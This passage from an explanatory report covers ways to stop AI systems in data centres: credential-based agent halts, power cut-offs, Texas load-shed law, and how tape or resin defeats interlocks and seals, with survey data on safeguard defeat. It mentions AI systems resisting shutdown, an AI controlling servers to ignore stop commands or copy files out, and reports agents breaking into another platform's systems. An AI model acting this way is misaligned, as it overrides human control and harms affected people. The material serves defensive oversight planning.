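Some companies are therefore building ways to stop an agent itself rather than the machine it runs on. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Unlike a breaker, this can work across sites. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. However, the product is software and works only where other systems check those credentials. It can complement a power cut-off but cannot replace one when the software itself has failed.

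A power cut can also stop things that people need. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of an international conference, gives two reasons why shutting down an AI system can be difficult: systems run in many places, and critical tasks have to pass to something else after the shutdown. In driving, for example, a specialised system would need to take over to reduce the risk. The paper treats building reliable shutdown mechanisms and fitting them into real systems as the main difficulty, and AI systems that actively resist shutdown as an additional problem.

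Cutting the power to a data hall can be dangerous, as it can be for a walking humanoid robot, which may fall over. The people and machines that depend on the servers may be hundreds of kilometres away and have no warning, so the cut-off can harm customers even when it is safe for the building. Operators need to prepare to hand over tasks long before an emergency, by listing what runs in each hall and setting up a simpler system that can take over each critical task. Without this preparation, the person cutting the power has to guess who might be hurt.

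### Abrupt and orderly shutdown

In an orderly shutdown, software shuts systems down in sequence. The servers stop accepting new requests, finish the current ones or send them elsewhere, and write unsaved data to the drives. A training run saves a checkpoint. The accelerators then go idle, the operating systems shut down, and someone opens the breakers last. Cooling pumps keep running until the chips stop producing heat.

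An abrupt cut skips all of this. Data not yet saved to a drive is lost, and files may be damaged if the power fails during a write. Investigators also lose the contents of memory, which might have shown what an AI system was doing just before the cut. The accelerators usually survive, because their heat output drops almost at once when they lose power. Cutting power to the pumps while the accelerators keep running would be more dangerous for the hardware, because the chips would then depend on their thermal shutdown.

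The main advantage of an abrupt power cut is that it does not depend on the servers' software. An orderly shutdown relies on the operating system, the management software and perhaps the AI system's own tools. In an ordinary emergency, such as a failing chiller, there is no reason to doubt them. But if an AI system or an intruder controls the servers, the shutdown commands may have no effect, or may give the intruder time to copy files out of the building. Disconnecting the network first would limit that danger without losing the contents of memory, though it would also end every legitimate service at the site.

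Response time matters as well. Axios reports that OpenAI has redesigned its emergency response after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That gives a person reasonable time to read logs and avoid needless stops, but it is six times as long as the batteries in the 100 MW example would last. A system with control of its servers could also send a great deal of data over a fast connection in half an hour.

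A site could combine the two kinds of shutdown. Staff would open the breakers at the inputs of the UPS units, cutting off both the grid and the generators and leaving the hall on its batteries. The software would then have up to five minutes to save its work and hand over its tasks. Because the batteries would last longer under a lighter load, a separate timer should open the UPS outputs after five minutes. Like the timer behind a robot's controlled stop, it would cut the power regardless of what the software did, but hostile software would have a few more minutes to operate.

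### The Texas cut-off for large loads

Texas law now provides for a cut-off outside the data centre's fence. *S.B. No. 6*, which both chambers of the legislature approved in May 2025, responds to the strain that data centres and other very large customers put on the grid. Butler (2026) says in *ERCOT Operations* that 1 MW can serve about 250 homes at peak demand, so a 100 MW hall takes as much power as about 25,000 homes. Utility Dive reported the argument that the law could prevent a repeat of what happened in the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial plants kept running.

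Texas law requires utilities to be able to cut off large customers during firm load shed, when the grid operator orders involuntary cuts in an emergency to prevent a wider collapse. Any equipment needed for this must be installed before the customer connects. *Texas Senate Bill 6* (Van Winkle, 2025), a presentation from the state's utility regulator, describes it as remote curtailment equipment. The utility must coordinate with the customer to the extent feasible, but the law does not require the customer's agreement.

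The duty covers customers that connected after 31 December 2025 and take power at transmission voltage, the high voltage used on long-distance lines. Certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities are exempt. The mandatory provision sets no threshold in megawatts, although Utility Dive gives one of 75 MW. In the law, that figure appears in the rules for connecting large loads and in a separate, voluntary scheme in which customers offer to reduce demand with at least 24 hours' notice.

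Another provision reduces demand on the grid without requiring computers to stop. It applies to large sites whose backup generators can cover at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, has used nearly all of its other options, it can have the utility require such a site either to reduce its load or to run its own generators. A data centre that runs its generators can comply and keep training a model throughout the emergency. Even a forced disconnection under the load-shed provision removes only the grid supply, because the law does not require the site to switch off its batteries or generators.

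Texas is still putting the law into practice. In July, Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the regulator had approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it reduce its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. On 18 September, the regulator adopted standards for connecting large loads, after dropping a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

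The system for sending the instructions is less developed. Butler describes a Large Load Curtailment Manager, software that ERCOT would use to tell sites to cut their demand when it expects a shortage. Subject to approval of the market rules, ERCOT wanted a first version by June 2026 for data centres that share a site with a power plant. Sites with large backup generators would be added later. In early September, ERCOT announced in *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026) that it would present the mechanics and draft rule changes on 6 October, before filing them formally.

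Other parts of the United States have gone less far. PJM wanted to be able to cut off big new users first if they had not secured enough power of their own. Federal regulators rejected that part of its plan and left the states to decide who loses power first, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. CBS News' *Pennsylvania Utility Commission one step closer to increasing consumer protections* reports that, under a Pennsylvania proposal, new data centres without a secured supply would be among the first to lose power in a shortage. The proposal would also bar utilities from listing them as critical loads, a status that protects customers from emergency cuts. The state commission expects to issue a final order at the end of January.

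## What can tape or resin do to a safety device?

Most devices that stop a machine or a data hall are within arm's reach of the people who work there. Tape or resin on such a device can make it signal that conditions are safe when they are not. It can also stop a person from seeing, reaching or operating a cut-off, or it can protect the device from interference. The material may look much the same in each case.

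### False reports of safety

A door interlock detects the door only indirectly. A switch on the frame responds to a part on the door, such as a shaped tongue or a magnet, which ISO calls the actuator. The control system treats the switch's signal as meaning that the door is shut. "Substitute actuation" means using another object in place of the actuator, which is why ISO's list of readily available objects includes adhesive tape.

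The signal no longer changes when the door opens. The switch, wiring and contactors still work, so the machine runs as it would if the door were closed. Fail-safe wiring does not help, because the current in the safety circuit never stops.

Tape on a safety switch often endangers someone other than the person who applied it, such as a worker on the next shift who may open the door and expect the blade to stop. In a data centre, the harm depends on what the sensor was protecting. Tape on a server's lid switch could expose a technician to live parts or leave the owner unaware that someone has been inside a machine that may hold a model's weights.

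An inspector might see the tape or notice that a machine runs with its door open. Inspectors can also find the problem in written records. If the maintenance log lists twelve repairs inside a server over a year but the lid switch recorded no openings, the switch is either broken or disabled.

Designers can make substitution harder with a coded actuator, which works only with a particular switch. ISO grades the coding as low for up to 9 possible codes, medium for 10 to 1,000 and high for more than 1,000. High coding rules out most improvised substitutes, but it achieves little if a spare actuator is within reach. ISO therefore counts spare actuators as readily available objects, along with uncontrolled spare keys for key-operated interlocks. Removing the switch with an ordinary screwdriver or wrench also counts as defeat.

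An amendment to an earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 2007) required designs or instructions that would leave no reasonably foreseeable way to defeat an interlock. How far designers had to go depended on how likely an attempt was and how much danger would follow if it succeeded. ISO describes the 2024 edition more modestly, as guidance on minimising the possibility of defeat. That seems realistic where tape is easy to get.

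### Obstructed cut-offs

Tape or resin can make a cut-off useless by preventing people from operating it, even if its electrical parts work perfectly. Tape can hold a cover shut or hide a label, and resin can fix a button in place.

Tape or resin on a safety device can endanger people caught in an emergency and anyone trying to help them. Firefighters are especially exposed because they may never have been in the building and have to rely on its labels. A worker shut in behind a guard lock is also especially exposed if something covers the handle of the escape release. If the emergency is an AI system that has to be stopped, the staff on duty lose a way of stopping it, and people far from the building may be harmed.

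Electronic monitoring is unlikely to detect the obstruction, because an obstructed button sends the same signal as a working button that nobody has pressed. An inspector has to examine the button in person and preferably press it.

Tape across a button is easy to see, but a hidden label may look like blank wall, so inspectors need a list of where the switches should be. A site that follows PE-10, the American control on emergency shut-offs, should already have such a list, because it has had to decide where the switches go.

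The text of PE-10 that Open Security Architecture reproduces also requires protection from unauthorised activation, so a cover is not always an obstruction, but it should be easy to get past in a hurry. A thin seal like the one on a fire extinguisher's pin breaks with a light pull and shows afterwards that somebody used the device. Several layers of strong tape may take a knife and half a minute to remove, which is too long for someone receiving an electric shock. A reasonable check is whether a stranger wearing gloves could operate the cut-off within a few seconds.

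### Tape and resin as protection

A tamper-evident seal is a strip or label placed across a joint so that it tears or changes when somebody opens the joint. Encapsulation means covering electronics with resin, either as a thin layer over a circuit board (conformal coating) or as a solid block that fills the casing (potting). Both keep out moisture and dirt, and a hard, opaque resin also keeps an intruder away from the components.

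A seal fails when someone opens the box and the seal still looks intact, so the owner has no evidence of tampering. If staff have stopped checking the contents because they trust the seal, the owner is worse off than with no seal. An inspector may notice a torn edge, a smear of old glue or the wrong serial number, but may also notice nothing. Independent testers, including a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, found that practised people could get past many common seals without leaving signs that an ordinary inspection would catch.

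The procedures around a seal therefore matter as much as the seal. A US Navy guide from the Naval Facilities Engineering Service Center covers how security staff should select, apply, control and inspect seals. The New Zealand government's security manual includes guidance from the country's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB). This guidance, *Tamper Evident Seals* (2025), points out that somebody could swap one seal for another without the security staff knowing. A register of which seal belongs on which piece of equipment reduces that risk, and agencies must keep one for Top Secret systems.

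The register only works if the seals differ from one another. myctrl.tools' *ISM-0195* reproduces an Australian control that requires uniquely identifiable seals on every removable cover of Top Secret cable systems in shared buildings. The register also needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can make a substitute seal look legitimate. Unused seals, like spare actuators, need guarding because a genuine spare makes the best substitute.

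### When FIPS 140-3 requires coatings and seals

The most detailed public rules on protective materials are those for secure electronics. FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that store secret keys and encrypt data with them. It shows what experts expect of a coating or seal that they assume somebody will attack, though it does not apply to power cut-offs.

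NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets four levels of security for data of different sensitivity and for locations ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected place. NIST adopted an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for the technical detail. The chip maker AMD summarises the physical requirements in *Physical Security* (2024), and the security testing company atsec (2019) gives a similar outline. NIST's draft of FIPS 140-3 (2009) gives more examples of acceptable materials, although NIST changed some requirements before the final version. The table combines the final requirements with examples from the draft.

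| Level | What the hardware needs | Where coatings and seals come in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | A standard coating protects the circuits from ordinary damage |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, and protection from view | The maker can use a tamper-evident coating, or an enclosure with seals or pick-resistant locks |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, with detection and response at covers and doors | Hard resin is one option, and any tamper-evident seals must be individually identifiable |
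| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure | In the draft, a hard coating could suffice for a single chip, but larger devices needed an enclosure that senses intrusion |

Resin on a circuit board is therefore very weak evidence of how secure the device is. At level 1, the coating serves the same purpose as the coating on a washing machine's electronics. At the higher levels, resin is usually one of several ways to meet a requirement, and the maker may choose a strong metal box instead.

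From level 3, the hardware also has to respond when somebody opens a cover, and AMD says it should immediately erase any unprotected secrets. In the draft, NIST stated that detection and response "are not substitutes for tamper evidence", so a device that erases its keys still has to show marks of the intrusion. One reason is that if the response fails, those marks would be the owner's only sign that an intruder may have copied the keys.

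A coating cannot stop an intruder who leaves the casing alone and pushes the temperature or voltage outside the range the electronics were built for. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) notes that level 3 now requires either features that protect against such conditions or tests of how the module behaves in them, while level 4 requires the protective features.

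This tamper response would be difficult to copy directly onto a power cut-off. A cryptographic module that erases its keys becomes useless, but its secrets are safe. If a power cut-off responded to tampering by cutting the power, anyone who damaged its casing could shut down the data hall. If it only raised an alarm, the hall would keep running, perhaps without a working cut-off, until someone checked it. An alarm seems the better choice where staff can respond quickly and another cut-off still works.

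NIST warns that a module that conforms to its standard is not necessarily secure. The standard aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. An attacker may have a lot to gain from the weights of a leading AI model, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against tampering among the open challenges for AI chips.

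According to NIST, certificates under FIPS 140-2, which FIPS 140-3 replaced, could support new systems only until 21 September 2026. FIPS 140-3, as NIST published it in 2019, refers to the 2012 edition of the international standard, but there is a newer edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025).

### Why resin is harder to judge than tape

An inspector who finds unexplained tape can usually peel it off and see what is underneath. Hard resin bonds to whatever it touches, and removing it may destroy the part. The site then has to replace the device, and replacing a breaker or safety relay may require a shutdown. Someone who wants to keep a machine running could therefore do more lasting harm with resin than with tape.

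Resin also hides what is under it. From level 2 upwards, FIPS 140-3 requires the components to be hidden from view, because an intruder who can see them can plan an attack. But a legitimate inspector can't see them either. If somebody altered the wiring before pouring the resin, the finished block might look just like an approved one. The inspector has to rely on evidence from before the resin set, such as photographs, drawings and the maker's serial numbers, or on an X-ray.

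The most serious problem is that resin can prevent testing. For secure electronics, atsec explains that FIPS 140-3 requires a design that allows testing of all the security-related services a module provides. At levels 3 and 4, the module must also repeat its self-tests automatically, and its documentation must state how often. These tests check the software and encryption through the module's own circuits, so resin does not block them.

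A safety device with moving parts cannot test itself in this way, because somebody has to press the button and the contacts have to separate. Resin over the circuit board of a safety relay may be acceptable, since a technician can still open the door and check that the relay's output changes, but resin in the moving part of a button or switch is almost certainly a fault, whoever put it there.

The position in which the part sticks also matters. An emergency stop button stuck in the pressed position keeps the machine from starting, so someone will investigate within minutes. If the button sticks in the released position, production continues as normal and the fault may go unnoticed.

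### How long can a disabled device go unnoticed?

A button stuck in the released position is a hidden failure, a fault that shows no sign until someone needs the device or tests it. The danger depends on how long the fault lasts, which depends mainly on how often someone tests the device.

Suppose that somebody disables a cut-off at a random moment, and that technicians test it every 90 days and would find the fault. On average, the moment falls halfway between two tests, so the cut-off stays disabled for

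90 ÷ 2 = 45 days.

With weekly tests, the average is 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 days.

Now suppose that people need the cut-off twice a year on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that at least one of these demands falls within a period of *t* days is

1 − e^(−2*t*/365),

where e is about 2.718. The second term is the chance that no demand occurs during the period. For 45 days the result is about 22%, and for 3.5 days it is about 2%. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation treats every fault as lasting for the average time. In reality, a fault could last anywhere from a few minutes to 90 days. Averaging over all those possibilities gives 21% instead of 22%, so the shortcut makes little difference here.

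Tampering can cause more failures than ordinary wear. Suppose somebody disables the cut-off once in ten years. With tests every 90 days, the cut-off would be out of action for an average of 45 days out of 3,650, so tampering alone would make it fail on about 1 demand in 80. A single safety channel would be far more reliable than this if it failed on 1 demand in 1,000 through wear. Weekly tests would reduce the failures from tampering to about 1 in 1,000 as well. For a device that people can tamper with, frequent tests may improve reliability more than better components would.

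However, someone who tampers deliberately and knows the test schedule can act just after a test and expect nearly 90 days without discovery. The chance of a demand in that time is about 39%, compared with about 4% under weekly tests. Tape makes the tampering even easier to hide, because the same person can remove it before each test and put it back afterwards, so every test would show a working device.

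Unannounced tests remove that opportunity. A NIST control on inspecting equipment for tampering, reproduced unofficially in *SR-10 Inspection of Systems or Components*, lets an organisation inspect at random, at a set frequency, or when something suggests a need, such as a change in packaging. The control's discussion concerns equipment that has left the organisation's premises, but the three options suit a wall-mounted cut-off just as well.

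Completely random tests would let accidental faults last longer, though. If the random intervals average 90 days, the average wait from any given moment to the next test is 90 days, compared with 45 for tests at regular 90-day intervals, because more of the calendar falls within the long gaps. It is better to keep the regular tests and add a few unannounced ones.

The calculation also assumes that a test would find the fault. A weekly look at the button would reveal tape across it, but not whether the breakers still open. If only a full test can reveal that, and the site runs that test once a year because it cuts power to the hall, a breaker fault lasts six months on average. With two demands a year, the chance that a demand comes before the test is more than half.

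Wiring several guards in series can also hide faults, because opening and closing a healthy guard can clear the warning raised by a fault on another. This is called fault masking, and it means that a test that opens only one door may miss a fault on another. ISO formerly covered fault masking in a separate technical report, then moved it into a binding annex of the interlock standard in 2024.

### Telling protection from tampering

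An inspector who finds unexpected tape or resin should first ask who applied it. It may have been the manufacturer, a maintenance contractor, a security officer or an operator who found the device a nuisance. Foreign material can also get into a mechanism without anyone putting it there. For example, ISO has a clause on how dust affects interlocks that work with a coded tongue or a key.

The next question is whether the person who applied the tape had the authority to do so. A technician may be allowed to work on a server but not to cover its lid switch. If a cut-off is meant to stop an AI system, the approval should probably come from someone who is not responsible for keeping the system running, since whoever has that responsibility has the strongest reason to avoid a stop.

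Whoever applies the material should also make a record at the time. For a seal, the record should include the serial number and its place in the register. For resin, it should include the drawing that shows where the resin belongs and photographs of what it covers. A temporary cover needs an end date, because builders who cover a smoke detector to keep dust out can easily forget to uncover it. If there is no record, the inspector should photograph the material before anyone removes it. Pulling the tape off at once would restore the device sooner, but it could destroy the only evidence of who had been there.

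Finally, the device needs a functional test, in which someone opens the guard or presses the button and confirms that the power goes off. The smoke detector may have a cover from an approved contractor, with a signed and dated form, and still fail to detect smoke. A cut-off that fails the test is out of service even if every form is in order, and people need another way to stop the machine until the cut-off works again.

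## How often do people disable safeguards, and why?

Detailed figures on how often people disable safeguards come from a survey that the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, ran between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that just under 70% of the 839 respondents were safety professionals and that 71.2% had more than ten years' experience. On average, respondents estimated that 27.2% of the machines in the companies they worked for or supervised had a defeated safeguard. On 17.2% of the machines, people defeated the safeguard temporarily for certain tasks, and on the other 10% it stayed defeated permanently. DGUV considers machines with permanently defeated safeguards particularly risky because they also endanger people who don't know that the safeguard no longer works.

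Nobody inspected the machines to check these estimates. DGUV recruited respondents at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through advertisements on social media, so people who already worried about defeating were probably more likely to answer. That could push the figures up. On the other hand, workers have good reason to hide a defeated guard from the safety officer, which would push them down. The individual answers also varied widely, and the averages differed a lot between groups:

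| Group | Machines with a defeated safeguard |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 27.2% |
| Wood and metal processing | 39.6% |
| Energy, textiles, electrical products and media | 23.6% |
| Chemicals and raw materials | 22.4% |
| Companies with 1 to 49 employees | 37.1% |
| Large companies (250 or more employees) | 23.1% |
| Companies where superiors tolerate defeating | 33% |
| Companies where superiors do not tolerate it | 22.9% |

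When asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1% named setup and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. All of these tasks usually require a worker to watch the machine move and control it precisely, but opening an interlocked guard immediately stops the machine. If the manufacturer provides no safe way to do the job, such as running the machine slowly with the guard open, the worker has an incentive to defeat the interlock.

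People also seem to disable safeguards less often when the safeguards get in their way less. In the survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors, and 32.1% said so of fixed guards. The figure was 14.9% for devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which workers generally find less of a hindrance.

Tampering sometimes starts with the machine's manufacturer. About a fifth of respondents (21.3%) had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards in their companies, mostly during installation, test runs and commissioning. Some said the manufacturer's fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with substitute actuators.

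### What superiors know

Just over half of respondents (50.7%) said that someone in their company had defeated a safeguard with a superior's knowledge. Only 16.9% gave a clear no. About a quarter (25.7%) knew of an accident caused by defeating a safeguard, and a further 27.1% knew of a near accident.

In companies where managers tolerated defeating safeguards, at least under certain circumstances, DGUV found that 10.9% of machines had a permanently defeated safeguard, compared with 5.7% in companies where managers did not tolerate it. Accidents caused by defeating safeguards had occurred in 36.8% of the first group of companies and 17.9% of the second. DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence on whether people defeat safeguards. Stefan Otto, who wrote up the survey, calls managers the best protection until every workplace has user-friendly safeguards that resist manipulation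 (*GERMANY*, a 2022 news item from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe).

He may well be right, since a worker who expects a reprimand has a reason to leave the guard alone. But the survey shows only a correlation, which has other possible explanations. DGUV asked whether a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, which is not the same as tolerating it. In a company with many defeated safeguards, a superior is also more likely to have noticed at least one. Company size could explain part of the difference, because small firms had more machines with defeated safeguards and their superiors were more often aware of the defeating (59.1%, compared with 45% in large companies). Even where superiors did not tolerate defeating, respondents estimated that more than a fifth of machines had a defeated safeguard.

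One of DGUV's figures on small firms can't be right. According to the results, 18.6% of respondents considered defeating safeguards acceptable or at least tolerable in exceptional circumstances, and all of them came from firms with fewer than 50 employees. Only 14% of respondents worked in or for such firms. The error does not affect the main estimates, but it is a reason not to rely on the finer comparisons.

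EUROGIP also attributes to the survey a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeating safeguards, some of them fatal. The published questions covered only whether an accident had ever happened, so they could not have produced that figure. The insurers may have estimated it from other data.

### The 2006 study and its 37%

People still cite a figure that 37% of safeguards, or of machines, are defeated. It comes from an earlier German study of the metalworking industry, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), published by a federation that is now part of DGUV. The study collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses.

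Accounts of the study disagree about what the 37% counts, but the report itself, which DGUV has put online, shows that it is a share of protective devices. The questionnaire asked what percentage of the protective devices on machines were permanently defeated and what percentage were temporarily defeated. The average answers were 14.11% and 22.72%, which add up to 36.83%. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), an English article by members of the research team, also counts devices. So does *Machine safety* (2012), an article in the German safety standards newsletter KANBrief, which gives the figure as around 37%. DGUV's press release from the time, however, said that tampering affected at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines.

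A survey that counts defeated devices can give a very different figure from one that counts affected machines in the same factory, because one machine can have several devices. Suppose 100 machines have two devices each, and 74 of the 200 devices, or 37%, are defeated. Those 74 devices could affect as few as 37 machines, if they are in pairs on the same machines, or as many as 74, if each is on a different machine.

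The figures of 37% in 2006 and 27.2% in the later survey don't show that defeating declined, because the first counts devices in metalworking and the second counts machines in many industries. The closest match in the later survey is wood and metal processing, where respondents put the share of machines at 39.6%. The estimates also depend on who answers. In the 2006 study, the inspectors' averages add up to about 38% and the safety specialists' to about 32%, and safety professionals dominated the later survey. In that survey, 57.3% of respondents believed that defeating had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% believed it had become more common. The majority may be right, but the two studies can't confirm it.

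The 2006 report also includes inspection results, in a chapter by the sensor maker SICK. In regular checks by SICK's staff, mostly on presses and other powered equipment, 52% of safeguards passed outright, 33% passed with conditions and 15% failed. These are the company's own figures and include faults of every kind, so they don't measure how often people defeat safeguards, but they do show how often safeguards in service need attention.

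### Why operators do it

For the second part of the 2006 study, inspectors filled in a long questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard during a routine visit or an employee pointed one out. They recorded 202 cases and, where possible, interviewed the operator. This method is more likely to pick up defeats that are easy to see, and the researchers acknowledge that it may under-represent others, such as changes made in software.

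Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average. In roughly three-quarters of cases, people didn't have to make or buy anything to do it, and in about 90% the change was quick to undo. Yet when people had defeated a safeguard for a special task, they left it defeated during normal automatic operation in 69% of cases. Most of the machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem.

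The 940 respondents to the general questionnaire explained in their own words why people defeat safeguards. Most of their reasons concerned the work itself, and 43% were about time (faster work, pressure to perform or higher output). Convenience was the second most common single answer, after faster work. About 30 to 40% of the machines on which people had defeated a safeguard for automatic operation or for setup had no safe way to do the job without defeating it.

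In Apfeld and colleagues' report, a managing director and a safety engineer from companies that make safety switches describe a guard that stays locked for a fixed time after the machine switches off, to allow for the longest possible run-down. The machine often stops sooner, so an operator with a production target loses several seconds on every workpiece for no visible reason. A sensor that detects when the movement has stopped could open the guard earlier and remove the temptation to defeat the interlock. They add that customers rarely buy the switches that are hardest to defeat, and they attribute this more to logistics than to cost. Many of these switches cost no more than ordinary ones, but an individually coded switch, for instance, needs its own matching actuator.

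Operators also saw less danger than the inspectors and safety specialists did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), the experts rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.23 on average and the operators at 2.53. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe at the machine, and only 3% regarded defeating safeguards as a sporting challenge. The researchers suggest that people who repeatedly do something risky without an accident come to believe it is harmless. They treat the experts' ratings as roughly correct, but the difference between the two groups does not prove that they were. Accidents had happened on 27 of the machines and near accidents on 13, but the defeated safeguard was not necessarily the only cause.

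Research commissioned by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, found a similar attitude among people working with computer-controlled metal-cutting machines. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* reports that managers, supervisors and operatives all felt that defeating interlocks was the norm. They associated this with setting up the machine, testing a new program, clearing away metal shavings and smoothing rough edges. The study was small, and HSE warns that its findings may not hold for the whole British engineering industry. Still, the tasks resemble those in the German surveys, and the British operatives also wanted a better view of the work than the guards allowed.

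### Assessing the incentive in advance

If people defeat safeguards because it makes their work easier, a designer can look for the problem before anyone tampers with the machine. The 2024 edition of ISO's interlock standard has a clause on designing machines to minimise the motivation to defeat safeguards, and an advisory annex about that motivation. The method for assessing the motivation comes from DGUV's research institute, and DGUV's web application *MaSeM* guides users through it.

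The assessor lists the tasks people perform on the machine and the operating modes they use. For each combination, the assessor asks whether the task is permitted in that mode and whether a person can do it without defeating a safeguard. If the answer is no, DGUV considers the machine unsafe, whatever the benefits of defeating the safeguard. Otherwise, the assessor judges how much a worker would gain by defeating it, for instance through faster work or a better view. A large gain creates a strong incentive, which the designer should reduce by changing the machine.

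Researchers have adapted the idea for companies that already own their machines. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a spreadsheet that covers 72 possible incentives in five categories and rates the probability of bypassing for each activity as low, moderate, significant or high. Safety practitioners tried it in four companies. The ratings depended heavily on the task. At one company, the tool rated the probability as high for clearing a jam from a conveyor and moderate for the weekly cleaning of the same conveyor, although the safeguard was the same. The ratings also depended on which incentives were present, not just how many. At another company, the tool rated the probability as significant for a fixed guard with only two incentives to bypass it, one of which was that people had to remove the guard to do the work.

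These ratings are also opinions, and they are more reliable if the operators take part. According to the study, an assessment by safety practitioners alone would be subjective because they do not run the machines. The method can identify where people have a reason to defeat a safeguard, but finding out whether they have done so requires an inspection.

### Drivers who defeat attention monitoring

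Driver-assistance systems in cars are the best-known example from a product that uses AI. These systems can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise them. Attention monitoring annoys a driver who wants to look at something else, just as a machine guard annoys an operator who wants to see the workpiece.

Businesses have sold products that defeat the safeguards meant to keep drivers attentive. In June 2018 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told one company to stop selling a device that suppressed the reminders in Tesla cars to hold the wheel. In 2021, testers at Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that evaluates products, got a Tesla to drive on a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated how well 14 driver-assistance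 systems from several manufacturers guarded against misuse and inattention. It rated 11 as poor, two as marginal and one as acceptable.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 after NHTSA found that the controls on its steering assistance might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added more warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

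The tests show how easily drivers could defeat the monitoring, but not how many did. It is also harder than in a factory to distinguish defeating a safeguard from ordinary inattention. A driver can satisfy the monitor without tampering with anything by touching the wheel whenever a reminder appears and looking at a phone the rest of the time. The monitor detects hands or eyes as a proxy for attention, much as a door switch detects an actuator as a proxy for the door's position.

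### What may carry over to AI data centres

There appears to be no survey of how often people disable safeguards in AI data centres, and the German percentages are not a good substitute. A metalworker opens the guard many times a shift to reach the workpiece, while most accelerators run for months without anyone touching them. Large technology companies are also more like the large firms in the German survey, where rates were lower, than the small workshops. The reasons people disable safeguards are more likely to apply to data centres than the rates are, and the strongest is probably the pressure to keep expensive equipment running.

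False alarms could create that pressure even if every sensor is quite reliable. Suppose that a training run uses 1,000 racks, and that each rack has a leak sensor that cuts its power by mistake once a year. One false alarm a year would hardly bother the owner of a single machine. Across the whole run, however, there would be

1,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.7 false alarms a day.

If each of them halts the run for 20 minutes, the company loses about 55 minutes a day, or nearly 4% of its computing time. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why someone might switch the sensors off or set them so that they never trip. Poor reliability and false alarms are also among the 72 incentives listed in the bypassing tool. Better sensors would help, and so would requiring two sensors on the same rack to trip before the power goes off, although that would make a real leak more likely to go undetected.

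Like the light barriers in the German survey, an emergency power-off button doesn't interfere with daily work, so staff have less reason to defeat it than a sensor that keeps tripping. They would have more reason after a few accidental presses, or if full tests repeatedly interrupted their work. A cut-off meant to stop a dangerous AI system might never be used in an emergency, and after years without one, staff could conclude that they don't need it, just as uneventful shifts reassured the machine operators.

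Disabling a cut-off on AI hardware would also endanger different people. Many machine operators defeat guards even though they risk their own hands, whereas a data-centre manager who disables a cut-off for an AI system might run no personal risk, and the possible victims could be anywhere. This suggests that self-preservation would restrain people even less than it does in factories, so the site would need to rely more on supervision and independent tests. Supervision is also limited if the manager's bonus depends on keeping the accelerators busy.

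A data-centre owner could borrow the two questions at the start of the German method, asking, for example, whether a technician can replace a coolant hose without disabling the leak sensor. If not, the owner could provide a maintenance mode that silences the sensor on one rack for an hour and then restores it automatically. It would also be wise to keep the cut-off for an AI system separate from sensors that trip often, so that someone who disables a troublesome sensor circuit doesn't disable the cut-off too. These measures suit people who want to get on with their work, but they would do little against someone who disables a cut-off to cause harm.

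## Why is tampering treated as a security matter?

Going by the German surveys, most people who disable a safeguard are trying to get their work done. At a site that holds an advanced AI model, it is still reasonable to treat an unexplained change to a cut-off as a possible sign of an attack. The argument has four premises:

1. People need the cut-off when other controls have already failed.
2. A disabled cut-off usually shows no sign of being disabled.
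3. Whoever disabled it had physical access to the site.
4. That person may have used the same access to do something else.

All four can be true of an honest technician who bypasses an interlock with tape to meet a deadline. The argument therefore gives the owner a reason to investigate, but it does not show that there was an attacker.

### Testing the argument against innocent explanations

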